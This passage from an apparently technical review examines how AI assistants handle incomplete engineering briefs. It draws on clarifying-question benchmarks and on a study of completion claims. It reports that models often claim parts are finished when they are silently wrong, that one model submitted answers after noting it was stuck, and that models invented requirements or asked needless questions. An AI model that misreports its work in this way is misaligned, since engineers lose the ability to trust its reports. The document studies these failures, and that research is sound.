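| Verification | Deflection calculation, to be repeated after any change to the bar or the load |

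When the engineer changes the limit, she or the assistant can use the record to find the affected script and drawing. If the assistant proposes a thinner bar, the record shows which requirement the height serves. Tracing requirements back to their sources also exposes invented ones. For example, there would have been no source to record for the temperature range that Claude wrote for the Bulldog vehicle.

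A list that the harness repeats every turn can prevent a repeated violation, but it can't show what else a revision affects because it contains only the requirement itself. A full record takes more work to maintain, and a missing link could still leave the old value in the script. If several agents share a job, they also need to work from the same record, since their beliefs about the design can diverge (see "How far to trust an assistant that says the design is finished"). The experiments on lists and reminders make traceability look promising for assistants, but they did not test it.

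## How much clarifying questions improve the result

If the bracket brief leaves out the direction of the load, the assistant can improve the bracket by asking, but four steps all have to go well. The assistant has to notice that the direction is missing, ask about it instead of guessing, understand the reply, and build what the engineer described. The reply may be ambiguous. If the engineer answers "along the wall", she probably means sideways, but a downward load also acts along a wall. Even an assistant that understood her correctly could still return the 20 by 32 mm bar because its checking script applies the load downward.

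Researchers measure the overall benefit of clarifying questions by comparing how an assistant performs with an incomplete brief, with the same brief and someone to ask, and with the complete requirements from the start. Questions could not have prevented the failures that still occur with the complete requirements.

### Paid commissions, with and without questions

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 100 software tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork, for each of which the client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original requests and the messages between clients and freelancers, and identified the requirements that mattered most for delivery, 512 in total. Each requirement has a question about it, a reference answer and tests. Two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the tasks.

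The agent plays the freelancer. It receives an incomplete request, a folder of files, and instructions to clarify important details. It can ask any number of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and answers from the complete requirements, and a supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it.

When the agent decides it has enough information, the harness freezes its context and starts two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent writes the software without further help and passes the task only if every test passes. In the other, it answers questions about the requirements, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one. The runs have to be separate because the questions could reveal what to build. For example, a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund reveals that some do not.

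Nine models took the test. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With only 100 tasks, the order of the top three is uncertain. Astra also helped write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it.

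Li and colleagues ran all three conditions with two of the cheaper models:

| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For Luna, the incomplete request cost 69 percentage points, and questions recovered 43 of them:

(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 ≈ 62.3%

The same calculation gives 51.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and 25 when given the complete requirements, so even the best questions probably could not have prevented about half of the 51 failures.

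The share looks larger if each requirement is counted separately. Luna's software met 37.5 per cent of the requirements without questions, 82.7 per cent with questions and 93.2 per cent with the complete requirements, so questions closed 81 per cent of the gap.

Some of the gain may come from learning how the tests run the software rather than what the client wanted. The tests call the software in a fixed way and require a fixed output format, and the agent has to learn some of these details from the client. An agent that asks no questions could write a program that does everything the client needed and still fail the tests because a command has the wrong name.

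### Gaps that nobody asks about

Most of the remaining loss in SWE-Clar comes from requirements that the client never fully stated. By the end of the conversation, agents had been told only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements in full on average, depending on the model. They worked out some of the others from the files or from partial answers, so their scores on the questions are higher than these percentages.

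These percentages depend partly on how the simulated client is told to behave. It must not reveal rules the agent hasn't asked about. If the agent requests the whole specification, the simulated client must ask which part the agent wants to discuss, whereas a real client might just send the document.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask clarifying questions without being told to, which SWE-Clar doesn't show. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of problems in real software projects, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details needed to solve it. When nothing in the prompt suggested asking questions, models almost never asked any.

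The researchers then gave agents a mix of complete and shortened reports, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened report and none of the complete ones.

| Model | Encouragement | Shortened reports it did not ask about | Complete reports it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mild | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
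| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mild | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mild | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Mild | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything. Qwen never asked, although it could solve about as many of the original problems as Sonnet 4. All these models are now old. The shortened reports were also much vaguer than the complete ones, so a brief that lacks a single fact would probably be harder to recognise as incomplete.

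In a separate test where the prompt required agents to ask questions, Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems as it did with the complete reports, and Llama solved 54 per cent as many. These figures are not comparable with the 62.3 per cent from SWE-Clar, because they include problems an agent can solve without asking. An agent that solved 40 problems from the shortened reports and 50 from the complete ones would score 80 per cent even if its questions did not help. The simulated user could also tell agents which files to change, information the complete reports did not necessarily include.

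### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps only become apparent once the agent starts exploring the task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps in 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. The gaps were missing facts, ambiguous statements and contradictions. One query, for instance, is for "overcrowded" schools, but the task doesn't define the word and no column in the database records it. The agent could ask a simulated person questions at any time. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed.

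Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3 per cent when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, its rate fell from 69.1 to 9.4 per cent. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0 to 17.3 per cent on the database tasks and from 67.3 to 1.3 per cent on the software tasks.

The drop is steep because each task has several gaps and the agent has to resolve them all. Opus asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. If a task has four gaps and Opus finds each one independently, the chance that it finds all four in one attempt is

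0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14

and the chance that it does so at least once in three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.14)³ ≈ 0.36

This is close to the 39.3 per cent that it actually solved. An agent can therefore ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

The size of the drop also reflects how Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, but that at least one model could usually solve when given all the information. The results show how well agents ask when they have to, but not how often ordinary briefs have gaps this serious.

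Opus asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could access the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task text. A reader has little reason to question a word such as "overcrowded" until they find that no database column matches it.

Even an agent that notices a problem may not act on it. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Some of the failures that Trinh and colleagues analysed came from runs in which the agent had nobody to ask, so the figure doesn't show how often Opus could have asked a question but didn't.

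Training can improve how assistants ask clarifying questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding each question that addressed a real gap and slightly penalising each one that did not. On tasks it had not seen, the trained model found more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This supports the earlier suggestion that assistants guess partly because their training does little to reward asking.

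Results are similar for small programming puzzles. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three facts from each of 419 puzzles and told six models either to ask a question or to return code. Five of the six asked fewer questions, on average, than there were missing facts. The best model asked the right question in 30 per cent of puzzles with one missing fact, and no model asked both right questions in more than 8 per cent of puzzles with two. Success rates were 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than with the complete puzzles, depending on the model.

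Not every deletion left a real gap. In one puzzle, Fang and colleagues removed a sentence saying that a stack of cards is never empty when the program takes a card. Readers could still infer this, because the remaining text said that the stack starts with 100 cards and that the program performs at most 100 operations. A model therefore had no need to ask a question, and the program failed because the model misread the text and started with an empty stack.

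### Answers misunderstood and requirements built wrongly

Once the client has stated a requirement, agents usually understand it. In SWE-Clar, when agents were asked about hidden requirements that the client had fully stated, they answered 2.8 to 6.4 per cent wrongly and another 2.4 to 14.9 per cent partially. A partial answer doesn't always mean that the agent misunderstood, since it may only have left out a detail. The agents answered straight after the conversation, so these figures exclude anything they might have lost track of while programming.

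The models also made errors when building the software. Each model explained between 6.1 and 7.8 per cent of the 512 requirements correctly in one run but built them wrongly in the other. Luna explained 254 requirements correctly, and its software failed the tests for about 31 of them, or 12 per cent.

In one of those cases, the software had to report an error if it received malformed historical data, but return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. Luna explained this distinction correctly, but its program began by converting whatever it received into a list. An empty dictionary, which is the wrong type of data, became an empty list, and the program returned an empty result instead of an error.

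Luna also met a requirement it hadn't stated. When asked how a filter should work, it didn't mention what the software should do when nothing matches, but its program returned an empty list, as the client wanted. Ordinary programming practice can supply such details, so the score on the questions somewhat understates what an agent will build.

Li and colleagues also tested letting agents keep asking questions while they program. Both models did much worse, with Luna's pass rate falling from 49 to 26 per cent and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39 to 13 per cent. Their scores on the requirement questions also fell, by 13 and 22 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, which would fit the difficulties that Raghavendra and colleagues found when requirements arrived during the work. Alternatively, the agents may have asked less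 before starting because they could postpone their questions, but the published results don't include the number of questions in each condition.

This result and HiL-Bench's are both consistent with an assistant that inspects the material first, then asks, and only then starts building. They seem to conflict because many gaps in HiL-Bench became visible only during the work. But agents in SWE-Clar could read the files before they asked anything, and Opus found so few gaps without the database because it could not inspect the data. The section "When to ask, and which question to ask" covers which questions are worth an engineer's time.

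### Missing and conflicting dimensions in mechanical parts

The best evidence on mechanical parts comes from ProCAD, a system that Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Clarify Before You Draw*. One model, the clarifier, reads the description of a part and either accepts it or sends the user all its questions in a single message. It then rewrites the description using the answers. Another model turns the new description into a program that builds the part. (The effect of questions on Yang and Wang's topology-optimization agent is covered under "Why a design can pass its checks and still solve the wrong problem".)

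About half of the 2,469 descriptions in the test were sound. The rest lacked an important dimension, such as the radius of an inner circle, or gave two different values for the same feature. GPT-5-mini introduced these defects and simulated the user who answered the clarifying questions.

Yuan and colleagues measured geometric error as Chamfer distance, the average distance from points on each shape to the nearest point on the other. The table gives it in thousandths. When they prepared the descriptions, they accepted any distance below 0.2 as a match. "Invalid" is the share of programs that did not produce a usable part.

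| Clarifier | Model that writes the program | Mean error | Median error | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.98 | 0.14 | 7.5% |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison of results with and without questions, because Claude writes the program in both. Asking questions reduced its mean error by 60 per cent. The paper's headline reduction of 79.9 per cent compares the complete ProCAD system with Claude in both roles. Both systems ask questions, so that figure measures how much better ProCAD is than Claude rather than the benefit of asking.

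A poor clarifier can make the result worse. When GPT-4o-mini asked the questions and rewrote the descriptions, the mean geometric error was higher than with no clarifier, although the median was lower. Some of the rewritten descriptions may have been further from the intended part than the originals. The comparison is not exact, because programs that produce no part have no geometric error to average, and GPT-4o-mini's questions halved the number of such programs.

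Yuan and colleagues kept a defective description only if it made ProCAD's program-writing model at least ten times less accurate. The gains therefore apply to serious defects and would be smaller for a random sample of imperfect descriptions. A low Chamfer distance also doesn't guarantee that a part works, because it measures the average distance between two shapes, which barely changes if a hole is slightly too small for its bolt.

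### How simulated users differ from real ones

All the results so far come from simulated users, who know the complete answer, reply patiently and never change their minds. Yuan and colleagues explicitly assume that their user answers every clear question correctly. A real engineer may not be able to. If the assistant asks which way the load acts, she might say "downward" because she has thought about the pump's weight but not about the pipe. The assistant would then have a wrong requirement that looks confirmed, and neither would have much reason to check it again.

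Real clients also settle some requirements late. In the conversations SWE-Clar is based on, about 31 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request emerged after the first quarter of the exchange. When a client changed a requirement, Li and colleagues kept only the final version. Their simulated client therefore knew from the start some requirements that the real client had decided on only during the job.

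The simulated client made mistakes even though it had the complete requirements. The supervising model sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies, about 300 of which were wrong. After revision, about 58 of the 561 were still wrong or newly wrong. Few real clients have someone to check their answers before the freelancer reads them.

There is little evidence from real people. *ClarifyGPT* (2023), an early system that asks questions before it writes code, had ten participants in its first evaluation. Its larger experiments then used simulated answers because human participants made the evaluation expensive and hard to repeat.

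Yuan and colleagues also used 100 of their descriptions to test ProCAD with people. Human annotators rewrote the descriptions to make them ambiguous and answered the clarifier's questions, and CAD experts judged the results. ProCAD scored 0.79 for resolving the defects, compared with 0.93 in the simulated test. Its mean error rose from 0.63 to 1.28, and the share of its programs that were invalid rose from 0.9 to 12.2 per cent. With Claude as the clarifier and ProCAD's model writing the programs, the mean error rose from 2.69 to 9.72.

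The two tests differ in other ways besides their users. In the simulated test, about half the descriptions were sound, which makes high scores easier, and a language model did the judging. The annotators could see the complete description and a picture of the part. The result suggests that human wording is harder to handle than a simulator's, but it doesn't show what happens with people who are unsure what they need.

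Two larger studies replaced simulated users with people in customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulators create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

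In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulated user also affects an agent's success rate. The same agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of retail tasks with one simulated user and 75.9 per cent with another. They then gave 18 tasks to people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time.

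Part of that pattern is probably due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, and some tasks that failed five times would have passed on a sixth attempt. Averaged over all difficulty levels, the difference is much smaller: the agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the simulated user and 45.2 per cent with the American participants. Among the American participants, the rate was 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

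The participants in both studies followed written instructions about what to ask for, so their goals were as clear to them as those given to the simulators. None of these experiments tested the harder case of an engineer who has only a partial idea of the bracket she wants.

Real users could also make questions more useful than the experiments suggest. SWE-Clar's client may not volunteer an unrelated requirement, whereas an engineer asked about the load direction might also mention the pipe, the gas line behind the wall and the new revision of the drawing. So although Luna closed 62 per cent of the gap, it might close more or less with a real client.

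## When to ask, and which question to ask

In SWE-Clar, agents could ask unlimited questions without penalty, and under those conditions Luna closed 62 per cent of the gap. In practice, each question takes up an engineer's time, and the job may have to wait if she is away from her desk. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how that time and delay compare with the harm a wrong guess would do.

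### Comparing a question with a guess

Let p be the probability that the assistant's guess is wrong, R the cost of the rework if it is, and q the cost of asking. Guessing costs pR on average. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

pR > q, or p > q / R

Suppose a bracket built for the wrong load direction takes 10 hours to redesign and remake, and a question loses the engineer half an hour, mostly by interrupting her other work. If the guess has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, guessing loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours on average, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 3 per cent, guessing loses 0.3 hours on average, so the assistant should guess. At 5 per cent, guessing and asking each lose half an hour on average.

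The assistant can also guess and disclose the guess. Suppose that correcting the bracket takes only one hour if the engineer notices the disclosure before anyone cuts steel. With a 20 per cent chance of a wrong guess and a 90 per cent chance that she notices, the average cost is

0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.38 hours

which is less than the cost of a question. If the assumption is one of 40 in a long list and she has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing it, the cost rises to 1.1 hours and the assistant should ask.

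Several questions sent in one message cause only one interruption. If the interruption takes 0.4 hours and each answer takes 0.1, a second question adds only 0.1 hours. It is then worth asking about the gap with a 3 per cent risk, which didn't justify an interruption of its own.

An assistant rarely knows p, but it may be able to estimate R, at least when a program can calculate how a design would perform if the guess behind it were wrong.

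### Calculating which answers matter

*Consequence-Guided Clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) bases the decision on such calculations and assigns no probabilities. Its method is for topology optimization and compares designs by compliance, which measures how much a structure gives under load. For a single force, compliance is the force times the displacement in its direction. The 20 by 32 mm bar has a compliance of 2 kN × 0.465 mm = 0.93 J under a downward load, and a stiffer bar would have less.

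The method works as follows:

1. A person lists the details that the brief leaves open and the values each could take. Every permitted combination is one reading.
2. A program optimizes a design for each reading. The lowest compliance it finds for a reading, V, is the reference for that reading.
3. The program tests the designs on every reading that is still possible. If a design has compliance C under a reading, its excess is C / V − 1.
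4. If a design's excess is at most 5 per cent at every remaining reading, the program accepts it and asks nothing more.
5. Otherwise, the program considers each open detail. For every possible answer, it finds the design with the smallest worst-case excess over the readings that would remain. It asks about the detail whose worst answer leaves the smallest excess, removes the readings that the reply rules out, and returns to step 3.

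If no design passes after three questions, the program withholds acceptance.

For example, suppose the bracket must be a solid bar with a cross-section of 640 mm² and no side longer than 32 mm. The best bar for a downward load is 20 mm wide and 32 mm high, and the best bar for a sideways load is the same bar turned on its side. The table gives each bar's deflection and its excess compliance, which here equals its excess deflection because the force is always 2 kN.

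| Design | Load acts downward | Load acts sideways | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm wide, 32 mm high | 0.47 mm, 0% excess | 1.19 mm, 156% excess | 156% |
| 32 mm wide, 20 mm high | 1.19 mm, 156% excess | 0.47 mm, 0% excess | 156% |

Neither bar passes without an answer to the question about direction, but either answer would put one of them within the limit. A square bar with the same cross-sectional area would be a compromise, but it would exceed the limit by 60 per cent in both directions.

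Yang and Wang always ask about the direction of a load, its sign and the amount of material, rather than leaving these questions to the calculation. Reversing a single load doesn't change the compliance, so the check alone would never prompt a question about whether the pump pulls down or pushes up. The 5 per cent limit is also relative to the best design found, so the engineer would have to check her 0.5 mm limit separately for every reading.

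One might think it enough to compare the best achievable compliance under each reading and ask only if the values differ. A small example with two springs shows why this fails. The springs share one unit of material, x and 1 − x, and the stiffness of each is the cube of its share. They carry forces of θ² and (1 − θ)², so their total compliance is

C = θ⁴ / x³ + (1 − θ)⁴ / (1 − x)³

The best choice is always x = θ, which gives a compliance of C = 1 whatever θ is. Comparing only these best values therefore doesn't show how much θ matters. A design made for θ = 0.5 has a compliance of 3.29 if θ is actually 0.2, which is 229 per cent above the best.

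The choice of question can matter just as much. One test task left both the height and the width of a load open, which gave six possible readings. The best design available at first had a worst-case excess of 671 per cent. Learning the height would reduce this to at most 0.06 per cent, while learning the width might not reduce it at all. The program asked for the height and accepted a design without needing the width.

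### Questions saved and computation added

The 36 test tasks come from research papers that describe a topology-optimization example incompletely. Of 132 examples simple enough for the method, 57 were still ambiguous after the researchers considered the text and figures. These counts are approximate because spot checks found screening errors.

The tasks had 134 readings in total. Yang and Wang treated each reading in turn as the intended one and simulated exact answers. The question counts exclude the questions the method always asks.

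| Policy | Questions | Accepted designs that failed a remaining reading | Reference designs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the default reading | 0 | 101 of 134 | 1.0 |
| Ask about every open detail | 188 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Check only the default design | 117 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Consequence-guided, faster version | 105 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Try one design for all readings first | 75 | 0 | 6.8 |

The default reading is the one the paper appears to show. In 26 of the 36 tasks, the design made for this reading did not satisfy at least one other reading. In 65 of the 134 cases, it did not satisfy the reading the test treated as intended. The test gives unlikely readings the same weight as likely ones, so this result doesn't mean that guessing without asking is wrong about half the time.

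The method asked 83 fewer questions than asking about everything would have, a 44 per cent reduction. Checking whether the default design was already good enough eliminated 71 of them. The rule for choosing the next question saved none compared with asking in a fixed order, because only 11 tasks had more than one detail left to ask about. The rule did help in a second version of the test with more open details and 240 readings, where the full method asked 336 questions instead of 531.

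The faster version postpones some optimizations until it needs them. Even so, each avoided question required about 4.6 extra reference designs, which took 169 seconds of computing for flat parts and 39 minutes for three-dimensional ones. That could be worthwhile if the engineer won't reply until morning. If she can answer at once, Yang and Wang recommend asking about everything.

Sometimes a small change to the design makes a question unnecessary. In one flat cantilever (a beam fixed at one end), moving the load away from the middle of the free end increased the compliance to more than 2,000 times the reference, because the load then rested on almost empty material. When the researchers required a thin solid strip along the loaded edge, the excess over the reference fell to 4.2 per cent. The 2,000-fold figure depends on how the simulation represents empty space and is not a physical prediction,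 but the strip clearly made the load's exact position matter much less.

The check can only protect against readings on the list. If nobody thinks of a sideways load, a design can pass under every listed reading and still fail badly on the wall. The reference designs may not be the best possible, and comparing against better ones pushed three accepted cases slightly over the limit, to about 5.1 per cent. Yang and Wang developed and tested the method on the same tasks, and they did not test it with real briefs or human answers.

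Claude screened the papers and drafted the first lists of readings, which both researchers then reviewed, but the main test did not use a language model to ask questions, answer them or make decisions. An assistant could in principle draft such lists from an engineer's brief, but in an exploratory test the lists still needed expert review.

### Learning which questions to ask

To rank questions about a faulty program, where compliance can't be used, *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) estimates which missing facts matter most from the results of earlier attempts. The researchers sorted the gaps in 112 poorly specified reports of software problems into six categories, then hid information from one to three of those categories in other reports. Across 700 such reports, hiding information reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent.

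The researchers estimated each category's importance by fitting a statistical model that predicts success from the information a report contains, then calculating Shapley values. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to different combinations of the others. The table gives the resulting weights and the share of questions that GPT-5 and the researchers' own model, CLARITI, asked about each category.

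| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the solution | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

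The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most, but the figures behind this claim are inconsistent. In their text, error information is missing from 33 per cent of reports and expected behaviour from 65 per cent, but their table has these figures the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both the most important category and the one most often missing.

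A question about an important fact is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if its answer was in the full report but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do. "Share the stack trace", for instance, is a request for a record that the program produces when it fails, whereas "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internal workings. For the bracket, the engineer would probably find it easier to say which way the pipe runs than to estimate the sideways force on the flange.

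CLARITI is a small model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on example questions, then rewarded it for producing sets of questions with four equally weighted qualities: the questions didn't ask for facts already in the report, weren't generic, could be answered, and concerned important categories. A set that scored too low on one quality earned no reward for the later ones.

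In the final test, each model could send one round of questions about each of 250 shortened reports. GPT-5 played the user and had the full report. The same agent then attempted every repair.

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
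| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41 per cent fewer questions. It led by 1.2 percentage points, or three reports. CLARITI achieved 88 per cent of the success possible with the full report. By the measure used for SWE-Clar, it closed 75 per cent of the gap, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.

One user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or came from the typesetting program's flexible spacing, which few users would know. For another user's report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none. But GPT-5 was better at noticing missing information when that required a deep understanding of the code.

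When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4 per cent, barely better than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its context. The evidence for this is weak, because the share of answerable questions fell only to 34.1 per cent. The agent solved 29.6 per cent of the problems with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were no more answerable.

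CLARITI applies average patterns from many past reports and can ask questions immediately. Consequence-guided clarification calculates how each answer would change the current design, but it needs a list of possible interpretations and a reliable simulation. An assistant could combine them by using CLARITI to propose questions and the calculation to drop those whose answers wouldn't change the design. Neither study tested this combination.

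### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version had a rule headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists this rule as a guideline, the level of authority that users and developers can most easily override. An engineer can therefore change what the assistant should do by telling it to finish without interrupting her. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the broader aim as understanding the user's goals and clarifying "assumptions and uncertain details".

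Later versions cover agents in more detail, because agents' mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version instructs agents to act only within a scope agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly. The agreement covers permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs. Agents should also minimize irreversible actions and disclose them.

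In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise says that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects.

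These rules concern R more than p. An agent could reasonably choose the bracket's corner radius without asking, because changing it later takes a minute. It should be much more careful about ordering steel, even if it is fairly sure of the load direction. The rules don't specify how large a risk justifies a question, so two agents could both follow them and behave quite differently.

According to OpenAI's release notes, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises could apply to a brief that wrongly assumes a wall is rigid.

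The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave this way. In AM-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol asked about defective briefs nearly twice as often in one harness as in another. Some of the defects may not have needed a question, but such a large difference suggests the published rules are a poor guide to how often an assistant will ask.

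A product can also make guesses easier to correct. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which shows the user its plan at the start so that she can redirect it while it works. If the plan for the bracket mentions a downward load, the engineer can correct that guess before the assistant has done much, and she doesn't have to answer a question if the guess is right. This works only if she is there to read the plan.

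### When fewer questions are better

The expected-value rule above assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If the chance of one is a, the assistant should ask only when

apR > q

In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, only 37 per cent of even the best model's questions were answerable. With a = 0.37 and the same costs as before, a question is worthwhile only if the risk of a wrong guess exceeds 13.5 per cent, rather than 5 per cent. Real users may know more than their reports contain, or less, so 37 per cent is only a rough guide. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

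Unnecessary questions also take time away from useful ones. AgenticTO, an agent for topology optimization, asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete (see "Why a design can pass its checks and still solve the wrong problem"). If each took half an hour to answer, they would take up more than 22 hours of an engineer's time. She might reasonably start answering questions without much thought, including a necessary one about the load direction.

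Guessing is also less risky when someone is watching and ready to object, as users often were in the *SWE-chat* sessions. A developer who reads each change as it appears may catch a wrong guess within minutes, which makes R small. But she can easily miss mistakes that are hard to see, such as a wrong load direction in a simulation file.

If an agent works overnight, a question at 2 a.m. could stop the job for seven hours, so it should inspect the files and ask its questions in one message before the engineer leaves. If it finds another gap later, it can often continue with the parts that don't depend on the answer, or prepare a design for each reading. For the bracket, it could prepare one design with the 20 by 32 mm bar for a downward load and another with the 30 mm square bar, which works in both directions, and note that the square bar uses more steel. Preparing both would take little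 computing time, and the engineer could choose in the morning before anyone orders material.

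## How far to trust an assistant that says the design is finished

Suppose the assistant calculates that the bracket with a 32 mm bar deflects 0.47 mm, then trims the bar to 29 mm to save steel and reports in the same message that the bracket is finished. The assistant checked the 32 mm version, but the 29 mm version it delivered deflects 0.62 mm. The engineer has to decide from that message whether to check the design herself.

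### Counting false claims

In *Done Is Not Correct*, the study that includes the ambiguous L-bracket, Rodrigues and colleagues measured how often such claims are false. In each of the 13 tasks, the model writes a program that builds a simple part, such as a washer, a stepped shaft or a flange with a ring of bolt holes. A grading program then checks the finished solids for dimensions, holes, volume and similar properties, with 122 checks in all. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) tried every task three times in each of three conditions, or 156 attempts per condition.

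In the single-shot condition, the model had one reply in which to write the program. If it was confident that the part met the description, it also wrote "DONE" and a confidence between 0 and 1. It never saw the part it had made. The 156 attempts ended like this:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Claimed finished, and correct | 98 |
| Claimed finished, usable-looking but wrong (silent failure) | 22 |
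| Claimed finished, but no valid solid (visibly broken) | 33 |
| Not claimed finished | 3 |

The models claimed to have finished 153 times, or 98 per cent of the time. Two rates summarise how far to trust those claims:

silent-failure rate = silent failures / all attempts = 22 / 156 ≈ 14.1%

claim precision = correct parts claimed finished / all parts claimed finished = 98 / 153 ≈ 64.1%

The 33 visibly broken parts lower the claim precision but do little harm, because the engineer discovers the problem as soon as she tries to open them. Of the 120 claimed parts that she could open, 98 (82 per cent) were correct.

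Few of the other 22 were near misses. When Rodrigues and colleagues doubled every tolerance, only two of the 22 passed, and halving every tolerance changed no verdicts. Typical errors were a missing counterbore (the wider recess for a bolt head) or bolt holes on a circle of the wrong size. Haiku made an 8 mm plate with four holes that stopped after 5 mm, a fault that would not be visible from above.

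### Measuring before claiming

In another condition, the harness ran each program and sent the model measurements of the solid, including its overall size, volume, and the radius, position and length of every hole. It did not provide the target values or a pass/fail result. The model could revise its program over about four turns. If it wrote "DONE" in the same message as a new program, the harness rejected the claim until the model had received that version's measurements. This measure-then-claim rule would have caught the trimmed bracket bar if the harness had reported the deflection.

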